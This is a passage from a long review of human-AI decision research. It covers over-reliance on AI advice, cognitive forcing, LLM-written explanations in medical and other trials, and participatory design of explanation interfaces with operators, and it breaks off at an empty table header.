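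Some invented figures for the fraud team show what an explanation can save. Suppose a full investigation of an order takes 5 minutes and always gives the right answer, and the AI is wrong on 20% of orders. Checking the explanation takes 1 minute and exposes every mistake, after which the analyst investigates those orders fully. The average time per order is then

1 + 0.2 × 5 = 2 minutes.

Compared with accepting all the advice, the analyst spends 10 minutes for each mistake avoided. Investigating every order would take 25 minutes per mistake avoided. But if checking the explanation took 4 minutes, the average would be 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 5 minutes, and the analyst might as well ignore the explanation and investigate everything. In general, checking saves time over investigating everything when

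time to check < (1 − AI's error rate) × time to solve.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers about as often with explanations as without them. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance because checking the AI's answer took much less effort than solving the maze.

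Over-reliance fell further when the explanations were easier to follow, and it also fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. In the last experiment, people thought the explanations were worth more money when the mazes were harder and the explanations were easier to understand.

This may explain why so many earlier experiments found no benefit. In Bansal and colleagues' law school task, reading the AI's argument takes about as much effort as reading the passage. Estimating a meal's nutritional content from a list of ingredients is about as hard as estimating it from a photograph. People had no particular reason to use an explanation when doing so was as much work as managing without it.

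The maze experiments are good evidence that people respond to effort and reward, but weaker evidence about workplaces, because every maze has an answer that a patient person can work out with certainty. A more readable fraud panel would save analysts time, but if it showed only the model's weights, they still couldn't tell whether the order was genuine. Incentives may also be weak at work, because the analyst spends the extra minute while the merchant bears most of the loss from a mistake.

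### Making people think before they see the advice

Organisations can also use cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes operators think before they can accept the AI's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs against ordinary explanations. In one, participants recorded their own answer before they saw the AI's. Another approach is to make people wait for the explanation.

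People who used these designs accepted significantly less wrong advice than people who only saw explanations. They also liked and trusted the designs less, even though they performed better with them. People with a high "need for cognition", meaning those who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited more than others. In a fraud team, the designs might therefore give the least help to the analysts who need it most.

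Vasconcelos and colleagues point out that forcing also made people in this experiment accept correct advice less often. Its effect on accuracy then depends on whether it is more common for only the person or only the AI to be right. In the example of 100 orders, only the analyst is right at first on 12, and only the AI is right on 22. If forcing made analysts 10 percentage points less likely to switch to the AI's answer in both situations, they would keep 12 × 0.1 = 1.2 more of their own right answers but miss 22 × 0.1 = 2.2 more corrections, so they would make one more mistake.

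Other evidence on asking people for their own answer before showing them the AI's is mixed. Spillner and colleagues cite a large experiment by Green and Chen in which this improved decisions, and one by Fogliato and colleagues in which it made people less likely to agree with the AI. In Spillner and colleagues' own data, people who spent longer on their first answer were less likely to abandon it.

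A recent trial found no benefit from forcing medically trained participants to answer before seeing an AI's advice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 people to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers call them physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's advice before they heard the recording. The other half listened and answered first, then saw the advice and could change their answer. The trial did not test explanations of the advice.

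All participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests. They then judged four sets of ten recordings, in which the AI was right 90%, 60%, 50% and finally 0% of the time. In the last set, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first set to 58% in the last, where the AI was wrong about every recording. Answering before seeing the AI's advice did not help overall. In the last set, people who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. The people who answered first therefore ended up agreeing with the AI's wrong answers 48% of the time.

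The accuracy of participants' first answers did not change significantly across the four sets, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led participants to doubt themselves instead of the AI. Answering first may have made this worse, because it gave them a record of disagreeing with an AI they believed to be almost always right.

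Judging by how much individual scores varied, the true gap in the last set could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. The experiment was also too small to rule out a modest benefit in the earlier sets. A real AI would rarely fail so completely, and the mismatched sounds and pictures may have contributed to the result. The trial is stronger evidence that answering first is an unreliable safeguard than that it does harm.

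Forcing may mainly affect how much weight people give to their own judgement, which would explain these results. Recording an answer first gives operators something to compare with the AI's advice, but it does not help them decide which is right when the two differ. To decide, they need evidence they can check or an accurate idea of how reliable the AI is on that kind of case. The fraud team could therefore ask analysts for a first answer only on the types of order where they are known to do better than the AI, and show them the relevant account history when their answer differs from the AI's.

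Recorded first answers can also help reveal when an AI system is failing. Only 6 of the 48 participants in the heart-sound trial reported, without prompting, that the AI had become less reliable. Yet those who answered first judged the recordings about as well as before while the AI got worse, so they should have disagreed with it steadily more often. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers monitor AI systems for such failures, since doctors treating patients under time pressure cannot easily notice them. A fraud manager who tracked the weekly rate of disagreement could likewise notice that a model was failing before any single analyst did.

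## Using written explanations from language models

Many AI products now include a paragraph written by a language model with their advice. For the $900 laptop order, it might read: "This customer usually spends about $60, and thieves often have expensive electronics sent to an address the cardholder has never used. Declining is the safer choice." An analyst can understand this in seconds without knowing what a contribution of +45 means. In most experiments, people follow advice more readily when it comes with text like this, but results vary on whether they make better decisions and how well they catch the AI's mistakes.

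### A plausible reason is not a record of the calculation

A SHAP score may be hard to interpret, but it describes the fraud model's calculation. A language model given only the order and the recommendation has no access to that calculation, so it writes a plausible case for whatever recommendation it receives. If the recommendation had been to approve the order, the language model could have written an equally smooth paragraph about a loyal customer buying a gift.

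Developers can tie written explanations more closely to feature attribution scores. In *Explingo* (2024), a language model turned SHAP scores into sentences for about 0.38 cents per text. Powerful models did this well, although giving them more sample texts to imitate could improve the style but make the text less correct. The sentences are easier to read than the scores but have the same limits.

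Some language models write out a reasoning trace before they answer, which looks like a record of how they reached the answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, cite evidence that a trace need not reflect the computation behind the answer, and that models can answer correctly after writing traces with no clear meaning. They add that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic appear to show users a summary instead of the trace. A trace may still help if it contains an argument that the reader can check, even if the model did not rely on that argument.

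### Lay people judging moles

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed comparison of written explanations with other kinds. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. In the first of two experiments, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The AI was right on 10 of the 12.

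Everyone saw the AI's prediction and its confidence. One group saw only these, while the others also saw a heatmap of the image areas that had influenced the AI, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, wrote the explanations to support predictions made by a separate image classifier, so it could not describe how the classifier worked.

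Participants judged each photograph twice. About half answered alone and then saw the AI's advice. The rest saw the advice first and then reconsidered with it hidden. The table gives the change in accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
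| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Every format that helped people more when the AI was right also hurt them more when it was wrong. This would happen if the formats differed mainly in how strongly they made people defer to the AI.

The averages follow from the other two columns, apart from rounding:

- written explanation: (10 × 13.4 − 2 × 21.1) / 12 = 7.65
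- confidence only: (10 × 8.6 − 2 × 14.6) / 12 = 4.73

Compared with the bare prediction, the text added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same at every level of AI accuracy *p*, the two formats would break even when

4.8 × *p* = 6.5 × (1 − *p*), which gives *p* = 6.5 / 11.3, or about 57.5%.

The written explanation would do worse than the bare prediction only if the AI were less than 57.5% accurate. At that level, both would leave people about 1.3 points less accurate than they were with no AI. The bare prediction helps only when the AI is more than about 63% accurate, and the written explanation only above about 61%. Judged on people's average accuracy alone, the written explanation is therefore better whenever this AI is accurate enough to be worth using.

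These effects might change over time, since people who noticed that the AI was often wrong would probably start to trust it less. The overall advantage of the text is also uncertain, because Xu and colleagues found no significant difference in final accuracy between the formats. The evidence for the extra loss when the AI was wrong is a little stronger, since that result was statistically significant, though only narrowly (p = 0.035).

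### Better on average and worse at catching mistakes

Over 1,200 photographs, this AI would be right on 1,000 and wrong on 200. Compared with people who saw only the prediction, people who read the written explanation would give 48 more right answers when the AI was right and 13 fewer when it was wrong. They would catch fewer of the AI's mistakes but still get 35 more answers right overall, because the AI is right five times as often as it is wrong.

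Someone who accepted every prediction would never catch a mistake but would still score 83.3%, compared with roughly 77% for people who had the text. If an organisation keeps a person in the process to catch mistakes, the last column of the table matters more than the average. The text's advantage disappears if each additional error on the AI's wrong predictions does more than about 3.7 times (48 / 13) as much harm as an additional right answer elsewhere does good.

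The quality of the written explanations seems to have mattered less than one would hope. Three dermatologists rated them for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, participants did 11.7 points better with low-rated written explanations than with heatmaps, and 9.2 points better than with similar images. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

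GPT-4V rarely described features that were not in the photograph. More often, it applied a real medical criterion to an ambiguous feature. When the classifier labeled one unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that "the shape of one half does not match the other half". Many moles are slightly uneven, and a lay reader cannot tell how much unevenness is worrying.

### Physicians who had little accuracy to lose

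In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians did a much harder task. They typed in up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, without a patient history or examination. Their first choice was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and 21.5 percentage points more often with its help.

The bare prediction helped the physicians most. Written explanations raised their accuracy by 17.7 points, 8.1 points less than the bare prediction did, but the plausible range for that difference ran from 20.7 points worse to 4.4 points better. The explanations therefore brought no measurable gain over the bare prediction. Wrong predictions hardly changed the physicians' accuracy in any format.

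Xu and colleagues attribute this resistance to expertise, because a physician can compare the text with a diagnosis already in mind, while a lay person uses it to form an opinion. A further 320 medical students did the same task, and more of them were "deferential", the researchers' term for people who were right only on images that the AI also got right.

The experiment shows that bad advice did not make physicians measurably worse, but it is weaker evidence that they recognised the advice as bad. At 11.5% accuracy, they had very few right answers for bad advice to turn into wrong ones, whereas lay people choosing between two options had many. The "deferential" label has a similar problem, because it also fits anyone who could not diagnose the two or three images that the AI got wrong.

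One advantage of the written explanations was that physicians' confidence tracked their accuracy more closely, with a correlation of 0.49 compared with 0.08 without AI. A physician who knows which diagnoses are less reliable can order a test or ask a colleague, but this experiment did not measure that benefit. Among lay people, the explanations made confidence a worse guide to accuracy when the AI was wrong.

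Whether people saw the AI's advice before or after giving their own answer made no significant difference to final accuracy in either population, but seeing it first appeared to increase deference. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from the lead author's department, Columbia DBMI, emphasises that this happened even among physicians, and most strongly with written explanations. Among physicians given those explanations, the share who deferred was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the AI first than when they answered first. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so the difference amounts to three or four people. This result adds little to the mixed evidence on asking people to answer first.

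### Radiologists reading step-by-step explanations

Radiologists benefited more from written explanations in an experiment by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. The researchers recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, giving 2,020 assessments.

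One group had no AI, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a short answer, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a reason for each, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

| Form of advice | AI's accuracy | Gain over no AI | How often radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 5.0 points | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on the list) | 2.5 points | 63.3% to 80.0% |
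| Step by step | 80% | 12.2 points | 30.4% |

(The ranges separate cases where GPT-4's explanation was right from cases where it was wrong.)

Step-by-step explanations outperformed the short answer by 7.2 points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 14.2. This effect is large for the field, and it was measured in professionals working in their own specialty.

However, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step did more than add explanations. It also made the diagnoses more accurate, by one case in 20. Radiologists gave the AI's diagnosis in at most 94% of the cases where it was right. If the step-by-step advice was right on all the same cases as the short answer plus one more, that case could add at most 0.94 × 5 = 4.7 points to their accuracy, and probably added less, since some radiologists would have diagnosed it correctly anyway. Under that assumption, more accurate advice could explain a good part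 of the 7.2 points but not all of them.

The researchers tried to remove this difference in two ways. First, they used a statistical model that accounted for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right. The step-by-step group's odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times those of the short-answer group. Second, they kept only the cases where GPT-4's output was equally right or wrong in every format. Radiologists then scored 94.0% with step-by-step explanations, 89.6% with the short answer and 95.8% with the list of five. The step-by-step format no longer had a significant effect. This second analysis is cleaner but discards many of the cases where the format could have mattered.

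The short answers averaged 63 words and often included a brief reason, so the experiment mostly compares longer explanations with shorter ones, rather than with bare predictions.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the AI's errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists gave the AI's wrong diagnosis about as often with step-by-step explanations as with short answers. The clearest difference was that they accepted correct diagnoses more consistently with step-by-step explanations, including some diagnoses whose explanations were faulty. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups.

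### Screening ideas without a right answer to consult

Someone judging whether a new idea deserves funding has much less to check an argument against than a radiologist, who can compare it with a scan. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) examines such judgments at MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with social benefits. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 real submissions. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendations, and some saw the recommendations with written reasons. According to a seminar announcement from UMass, the AI was GPT-4, and 72 of the evaluators were experts.

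Evaluators who had the AI's help were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding written reasons made evaluators more likely to follow the recommendations, but their decisions were no better than with the recommendations alone.

The researchers' account of the experiment has become less favourable to written reasons over time. An early working paper was titled *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025). The conference version reported that people given AI recommendations, with or without written reasons, made better decisions than people working alone. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes a later version in which only the recommendations without reasons improved decisions. In that version, the written reasons led evaluators to reject more ideas that an independent expert panel would have advanced. In all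 these versions, adding reasons to the recommendation did not help. They all measure decision quality against expert opinion, which may undervalue unconventional ideas.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar failure on predictions with a known answer. People who saw only the AI's prediction followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong. Written explanations made people follow the AI more overall, but reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on right ones. People's decisions did not become meaningfully more accurate, even though the AI was fairly accurate.

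### Reasoning traces and arguments on both sides

Palod and colleagues deliberately chose a task in which participants could not check an AI's answers themselves. High school graduates judged whether the AI had correctly answered each of eight questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The AI was right on four. There were five groups of 25 people, and participants earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

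The table gives their results. The figures for wrong answers follow from the others, because half the answers were wrong.

| Shown with the question | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning trace | 65% | 52% | 56% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 60% |
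| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

Palod and colleagues' results are more favourable to traces and one-sided arguments than their conclusion, which is that these formats persuade people without informing them. People who saw only the answer made the fewest correct judgements, and the answers they accepted were the most likely to be wrong. A one-sided argument raised acceptance of right answers by 14 points and of wrong answers by only 5.

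Arguments for and against were the most useful, because people accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than with the answer alone. But with about 200 judgements in each group, a difference of six or seven points in accuracy could easily be chance. Offering alternatives does not reliably solve the problem by itself. The list of five diagnoses also gave radiologists alternatives, yet they followed its wrong first choices more than any other advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and so discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth.

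The layout of a reasoning trace may affect how well people can check it. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 participants recruited in university classes to look for errors in solutions by OpenAI's GPT-5. Each solution appeared in six formats, including a bare answer, a plain sequence of steps, a plan followed by its execution, and a problem broken into smaller problems. The researchers planted one error in some of the solutions and left the others correct.

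More people preferred the plan (26%) than the plain steps (22%), but people found the planted error less often with the plan (57.1%) than with plain steps (95.5%). They also reported errors in more of the correct solutions with the plan (19.2%) than with plain steps (7.7%). Breaking the problem into smaller ones came close to plain steps for finding errors (90.5%) but had the highest rate of false alarms (20.8%).

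The gap in false alarms seems to come from only three answers, since the percentages fit 2 false alarms among 26 correct solutions with plain steps and 5 among 26 with the plan. The gap in finding errors is much larger. Participants also saw the same problem in all six formats, so they could compare a faulty version with a correct one, which an operator cannot do. People preferred a format that helped them less, which agrees with the earlier food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues.

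### Visual puzzles and law school questions

In *The Persuasion Paradox*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that written explanations barely helped on one task and helped a great deal on another. After the experiment mentioned earlier, in which people knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, they ran two larger ones, on visual puzzles and on law school admission questions. In both, the AI was right on six of ten questions, and each group had 20 people.

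| Task | Prediction only | With the AI's probabilities | With a written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 53.5% | 60.5% | 57.0% |
| Law school questions | 48.5% | 47.0% | 72.5% |

On the law school questions, people with written explanations agreed with the AI's right answers 89.2% of the time, compared with 62.5% for people who saw only the prediction. When the AI was wrong, people with explanations found the right answer 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for those without. The explanations helped in both cases, so there is no break-even AI accuracy below which they would do more harm than good. People did worse with explanations by human experts than with these, scoring 55.5%.

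This result conflicts with the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, who found that short arguments did not help on the same type of question. Their comparison group also saw the AI's confidence, but Cohen and colleagues found that probabilities did not help on these questions, so this difference probably doesn't fully explain the conflict. The newer explanations may have been better, or the effect may have been unusually large by chance, with only 20 people per group. Cohen and colleagues did not measure how well people answered these questions without AI, so the 72.5% does not establish complementary performance, even though it is higher than the AI's 60%.

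In the first version of their paper, Cohen and colleagues described a general paradox in which fluent explanations raise confidence and reliance without reliably improving accuracy. They also claimed that probabilities worked significantly better than explanations on the visual puzzles. In August 2026 they revised the paper and renamed it *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They now report that nothing they added to the prediction significantly improved accuracy on the puzzles, and conclude that the best support depends on the task. They acknowledge that they cannot isolate the cause of the differences between tasks, because the tasks also differed in the AI model and the quality of the explanations.

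### What might reconcile the results

Lay people judging moles did better on average with the text because they deferred more to an AI that was right 83% of the time. The AI's accuracy does not explain the gain on the law school questions, which was the largest of all even though the AI was right only 60% of the time.

Expertise does not predict who will benefit from good explanations. Physicians looking at skin diseases did not measurably benefit from written explanations, while radiologists apparently did, and students without legal training benefited most. Expertise may protect people from bad advice, as the comparison with medical students suggests, but experience in judging innovations did not stop evaluators from following the AI when it wrongly recommended rejection.

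Fok and Weld's emphasis on whether readers can check the text fits the results best. A reader can compare an argument about a law school question with the passage on the same page. A lay person cannot tell how uneven a mole must be to be worrying, and nobody can look up whether a new idea will succeed. The visual puzzles also fit if one accepts Cohen and colleagues' suggestion that turning a verbal explanation back into shapes takes extra effort. The radiology results fit less well, because specialists with the scans in front of them caught no more wrong diagnoses with the longer argument than with the short answer.

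This reading also has the same weakness as Fok and Weld's, which is that it was made after the results were known. A stronger test would give people the same case and the same AI advice, then randomly assign each person a text they can check or one they cannot. For the fraud team, one version might cite an entry in the account history for every statement and include the best reason to doubt the recommendation, while the other would give only a general argument. The team would need to compare both versions with the score alone and report the results separately for orders that the AI got wrong.

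All the models that researchers have identified in these experiments are now old. GPT-4V, which wrote the dermatology explanations, dates from 2023. The radiologists worked in late 2025 with a version of GPT-4 from early 2024. Palod and colleagues used traces from DeepSeek R1, released in January 2025. The visual puzzles used Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, and the law school questions used ChatGPT-5. GPT-5, the newest of these models, came out in August 2025. Current models make fewer mistakes, so following them leads to the right decision more often. But their explanations for the remaining mistakes may also be more convincing, and operators who rarely see an error get little practice spotting one.

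## Designing explanations with the people who will use them

A fraud team that wants an explanation analysts can check still has to decide what to put in it, and a common recommendation is to decide this with the analysts. In participatory design, the future users of a system help to design it in joint sessions with its developers. These sessions often reveal misunderstandings, and users tend to like the results. Researchers have not yet shown that explanations designed this way lead to better decisions.

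The procedure has six steps.

| Step | What it produces | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Observe the work | A description of how operators decide, from what information and in how much time | The visit misses the difficult cases, or people work differently while someone watches |
| Collect operators' questions | A list of what the explanation has to answer | Operators who have never used such a system cannot say what they would ask |
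| Build a prototype | A sketch or working screen that operators can react to | A sketch looks clear because nobody has to decide anything with it |
| Hold joint design sessions | Changed, rejected and new designs | Operators only choose among the designers' ideas |
| Test on site | A list of misreadings and obstacles | The testers ask for opinions and never check understanding |
| Revise and test again | A corrected version | The correction causes a new problem |

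### From watching the work to a list of questions

Watching people make a decision can show which part of it needs support. MIT News describes how two researchers, Zytek and Liu, visited a child welfare department in Colorado in 2019. Its call screeners assess reports of possible child maltreatment, and the department was introducing a model that scored each report for the likelihood that the child would be removed from home. Teams of screeners spent about ten minutes on each case, most of it discussing risk factors. The researchers therefore designed a screen that showed how each factor had influenced the score.

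*Human-Centered Explainable AI for Process Industries*, a guidebook from the European research project EXPLAIN, recommends interviewing operators about their work. The suggested questions first cover what the process is, why it matters and what can go wrong, and then whether the operators' existing systems are always correct. Few industrial operators have worked with a mature AI system, so asking them directly which explanations they need would yield little useful information.

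The guidebook then turns each need into a question that an operator might ask. It takes this idea from Liao, Gruen and Miller (2020), in *Questioning the AI*, who built a "question bank" for designers. They listed the kinds of explanation that existing methods could produce and worked out which questions each kind could answer. The bank has nine categories, which the fraud team could fill in for the $900 laptop order like this:

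| Category | An analyst's question | What could answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Did the training data include gift orders? | Documentation |
| Output | Does 580 mean a 58% chance of fraud? | Documentation |
| Performance | How often is the AI wrong on orders like this? | Documentation, or a warning on screen |
| How | What does the model look at in general? | The inputs with the most weight overall |
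| Why | Why did this order score 580? | Feature attribution |
| Why not | Why didn't the system approve it? | A counterfactual, or a similar order that it approved |
| What if | What if the addresses matched? | A new score for the altered order |
| How to be that | What is the smallest change that gets it under 500? | A counterfactual |
| How to still be this | How cheap could the laptop be and still need review? | A rule that holds the result fixed |

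A panel of six feature attributions answers only one of the nine.

Liao and colleagues took the bank to 20 designers of AI products at IBM and collected 170 questions that the products' users had asked or might ask. The nine categories covered 124 of them. Another 22 made sense only for one product, and the remaining 24 yielded five new kinds of question for the bank. Those 46 questions, more than a quarter of the total, fell outside a list drawn from what explanation methods can do, which is a good reason to collect operators' questions before showing them the list. The researchers heard the users' questions only through designers, and the users themselves might have asked different ones.

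How often people ask a question is a poor guide to how much the answer helps them make a decision. Users of one tool that predicts late deliveries wanted to know the reason for a delay because it determined what they did next. They could do nothing about the weather, but a phone call might fix a smaller problem. So the fraud team should ask analysts what they would do differently after each possible answer, and drop any question whose answers wouldn't change what they do.

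Designers also described obstacles that have little to do with explanations. Product teams were reluctant to spend the time, and many designers lacked the technical knowledge to match a question with a method. One designer said doctors cared most about keeping their workflow uninterrupted.

### What pulp-mill operators changed

Hashmati, Wärnberg and colleagues (2025), in *eXplainable AI Interfaces With (and for) Expert Operators*, give the most detailed account of joint design sessions. They worked at a mill that cooks wood chips into pulp for paper. Its operators try to keep the pulp's Kappa value steady, which measures how much lignin, the substance that binds wood fibres together, remains in the pulp. An adjustment usually takes several hours to show its effect, so a forecast of Kappa would help. The researchers were designing an interface that explained such a forecast and let operators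 give feedback to improve it.

The researchers began by interviewing five operators in the control room. The operators had already used an explainable AI interface with a feedback feature, which had been unsuccessful, and the researchers asked them about it. The operators wanted to communicate with an AI briefly and directly, much as they would with a colleague. They would keep giving feedback only if they could see that the system used it.

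Six operators then took part in three design sessions, each with two operators and two researchers. The operators received printed designs, which they could alter, discard or add to.

| What the researchers proposed | How the operators responded |
|---|---|
| Rating the AI's predictions | They would tire of it, because only the AI would benefit |
| Drawing their own prediction on a graph | They preferred to enter changed conditions and see how the forecast moved |
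| Scores for giving feedback | Competition was unsuitable among colleagues with the same goal, though a shared score might work |
| Statistics showing how the AI had improved | Useful |

The "what if" graph emerged in the first session, and the other two groups liked it too. Finally, three operators who had not taken part before each tried an interactive mock-up from their control room for about 45 minutes. They welcomed the graph because they currently guess what an adjustment will do, but they were sceptical about collecting points of any kind.

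Hashmati and colleagues drew eight recommendations from this. Operators should learn something useful as soon as they give feedback, and they should be able to choose between several models. They should have a quick way to give feedback, an efficient way to add detail (such as dragging a sensor into a comment), and an option to write text. The interface should display earlier feedback and show how it has improved the AI. Designers should avoid scores and rewards unless they are unobtrusive and operators opt in.

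The sessions prevented some wasted work. The researchers had proposed scores because studies elsewhere had found that game-like features increase use, and a team that relied on those studies would have added scores that these operators did not want.

But the operators' favourite idea has two problems that they could not be expected to find in a mock-up. The forecast in the final design covers only 90 minutes, while adjustments usually take hours to work. More seriously, a forecasting model learns which readings go together, and this can differ from what happens when someone intervenes. Suppose operators usually turn up the heat when they expect Kappa to be too high. The mill's records will then show high temperatures alongside high Kappa values, even though more heat lowers Kappa. A model trained on those records might forecast that extra heat will raise Kappa. Developers therefore still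 have to check that the model can provide what operators say would be useful.

### What operators misread on site

Operators may be especially likely to mistake a forecast for a statement about cause and effect. Zhang, Brorsson and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered Explainable-Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, tested a prototype with eight control room operators in copper mining and six in pulp making. At the mine, the model predicted the results of flotation, which separates copper minerals from crushed rock. At the mill, it predicted the Kappa number, a measure of the lignin left in the pulp. Before building anything, the researchers visited both sites, studied the operators' work and drew up requirements.

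The prototype displayed the forecast, a grid showing how important each sensor was to the model, the sensors' readings, and how accurate past forecasts had been. Most operators did not understand the grid at first glance. Those who knew less about AI commonly read an important input as a cause of the predicted value, so pulp operators were puzzled that Kappa was important for predicting Kappa. The explanation was correct, since recent readings are often a good guide to the next ones, but Kappa does not cause itself. At the mine, the grid also included inputs such as the day of the month, which operators do not consider when they think about flotation.

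Some operators made a different mistake with the accuracy display. Its ranges showed how far past forecasts had been from the actual values, but these operators thought they showed where copper recovery or Kappa should stay. An operator who acted on that reading would be using the model's past errors as operating limits for the plant. Even after the researchers explained the display, operators generally didn't use it to judge the forecast.

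The model only made predictions, but most participants also thought that it adjusted the important inputs by itself to improve the results, and a few believed it could directly change the chemicals at the mine or the cooking at the mill. The mistake is understandable, because both plants have many automatic controls that do act by themselves. It could also be dangerous, since an operator who expects the system to correct a problem may wait for it to do so.

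The grid helped in only one way, by leading operators to check the most heavily weighted sensors first. But they still had to find one sensor, remember its values and scroll to the next, whereas their normal control system plots several sensors on one graph.

Fourteen people are enough to find problems like these. If a share *p* of all operators would misread a display, the chance that at least one of *n* test users does so is

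1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The formula gives a test with eight users a 90% chance of revealing a mistake that a quarter of operators would make, and a test with three users a 58% chance. For a mistake that one in 20 would make, the chance with eight users is only 34%. A small test will therefore usually find common misunderstandings but miss rare ones, and it cannot measure how common either kind is. The formula also assumes that the researchers notice the mistake. They are more likely to notice it if they ask "What should you do if Kappa leaves this band?" than if they ask whether the display is clear.

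The EXPLAIN guidebook shows a flotation dashboard from the same project, with plots of the sensors, a choice of models and comparisons with similar past situations. Operators found the sensor overview more useful than the list of models, although they appreciated being able to explore different predictions. Some still understood the band showing the forecast's uncertainty better than others. The comparisons with the past were promising, but the dashboard drew old trends on top of current data, which could be confusing. Revising the dashboard had improved some things but introduced a new difficulty, so the last version needs testing as much as the first.

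Feature importance did much better at a power plant in the same project. The AI flagged unusual behaviour in the machinery, and operators rated feature importance the most helpful explanation because it would help them locate the fault. They needed to know where to send someone to look, not what had caused the model's output. A design that failed for forecasting may therefore suit another job, and asking operators in general whether they like feature importance won't show which jobs it suits.

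### When operators object to the prediction itself

Joint sessions can also raise doubts about whether an explanation should exist at all. For *Why Do I Care What's Similar?* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed 12 call screeners and supervisors in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who had used a risk score for child maltreatment reports for years. The score runs from 1 to 20 and estimates how likely the child is to be placed outside the home within two years. To dismiss a report that scores 18 or more, a supervisor has to go through a special override process.

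The researchers made two visits over two weeks. They started with three design ideas, mostly about the score's uncertainty and comparisons with past cases, and expanded the set to ten after watching the work and discussing these ideas. The workers strongly favoured designs that would help them understand the score, add their own knowledge of a case or give feedback. But the ideas about uncertainty and similar cases made the workers uncomfortable with statistical prediction itself, including the assumption that other families' histories are a reason to decide a certain way about this family.

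Screeners raised the same objection in Zytek and Liu's project. *Sibyl* (2021) describes a screen that showed the histories of similar past cases, which the researchers had hoped would increase trust. Screeners feared it would lead to bad decisions. Their profession discourages deciding a case by its resemblance to others, because this can introduce bias and become self-fulfilling. If a department investigates families because they resemble earlier ones, it will find and record more about them, which makes the next similar family look riskier. The researchers left the screen out of their formal study, though county officials suggested using it outside live decisions to investigate odd predictions.

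By contrast, Healthcare IT News reports that more than 90% of screeners found it useful to see individual risk factors, and that seeing them generally increased screeners' trust in the predictions.

The screeners may well be right about similar cases, but nobody tested whether they are. In the food experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, people preferred explanations that listed ingredients but made better decisions with explanations that showed similar meals. A fraud team that let analysts vote on designs could likewise discard the more useful one. The screeners' objection deserves more weight than a vote because it includes a principle about how to treat families, which an experiment on accuracy could not overrule.

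### Nurses and shift planners

*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), a hospital study, comes closest to testing explanations designed with experts. The researchers developed a prototype over several rounds, which included a design session with an experienced shift planner. It forecasts how much care patients will need and how many staff will be absent over the next 30 days, then suggests schedule changes. Twelve ward managers or assistant managers, who plan shifts regularly, and four registered nurses tested it.

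In the part of the study about advice, each participant saw two versions in random order. Each version contained six suggestions to accept or decline, such as giving a particular nurse a day off. One version added a short reason under each suggestion, for example that it reduced overstaffing. Participants wore eye-tracking glasses.

| Measure | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
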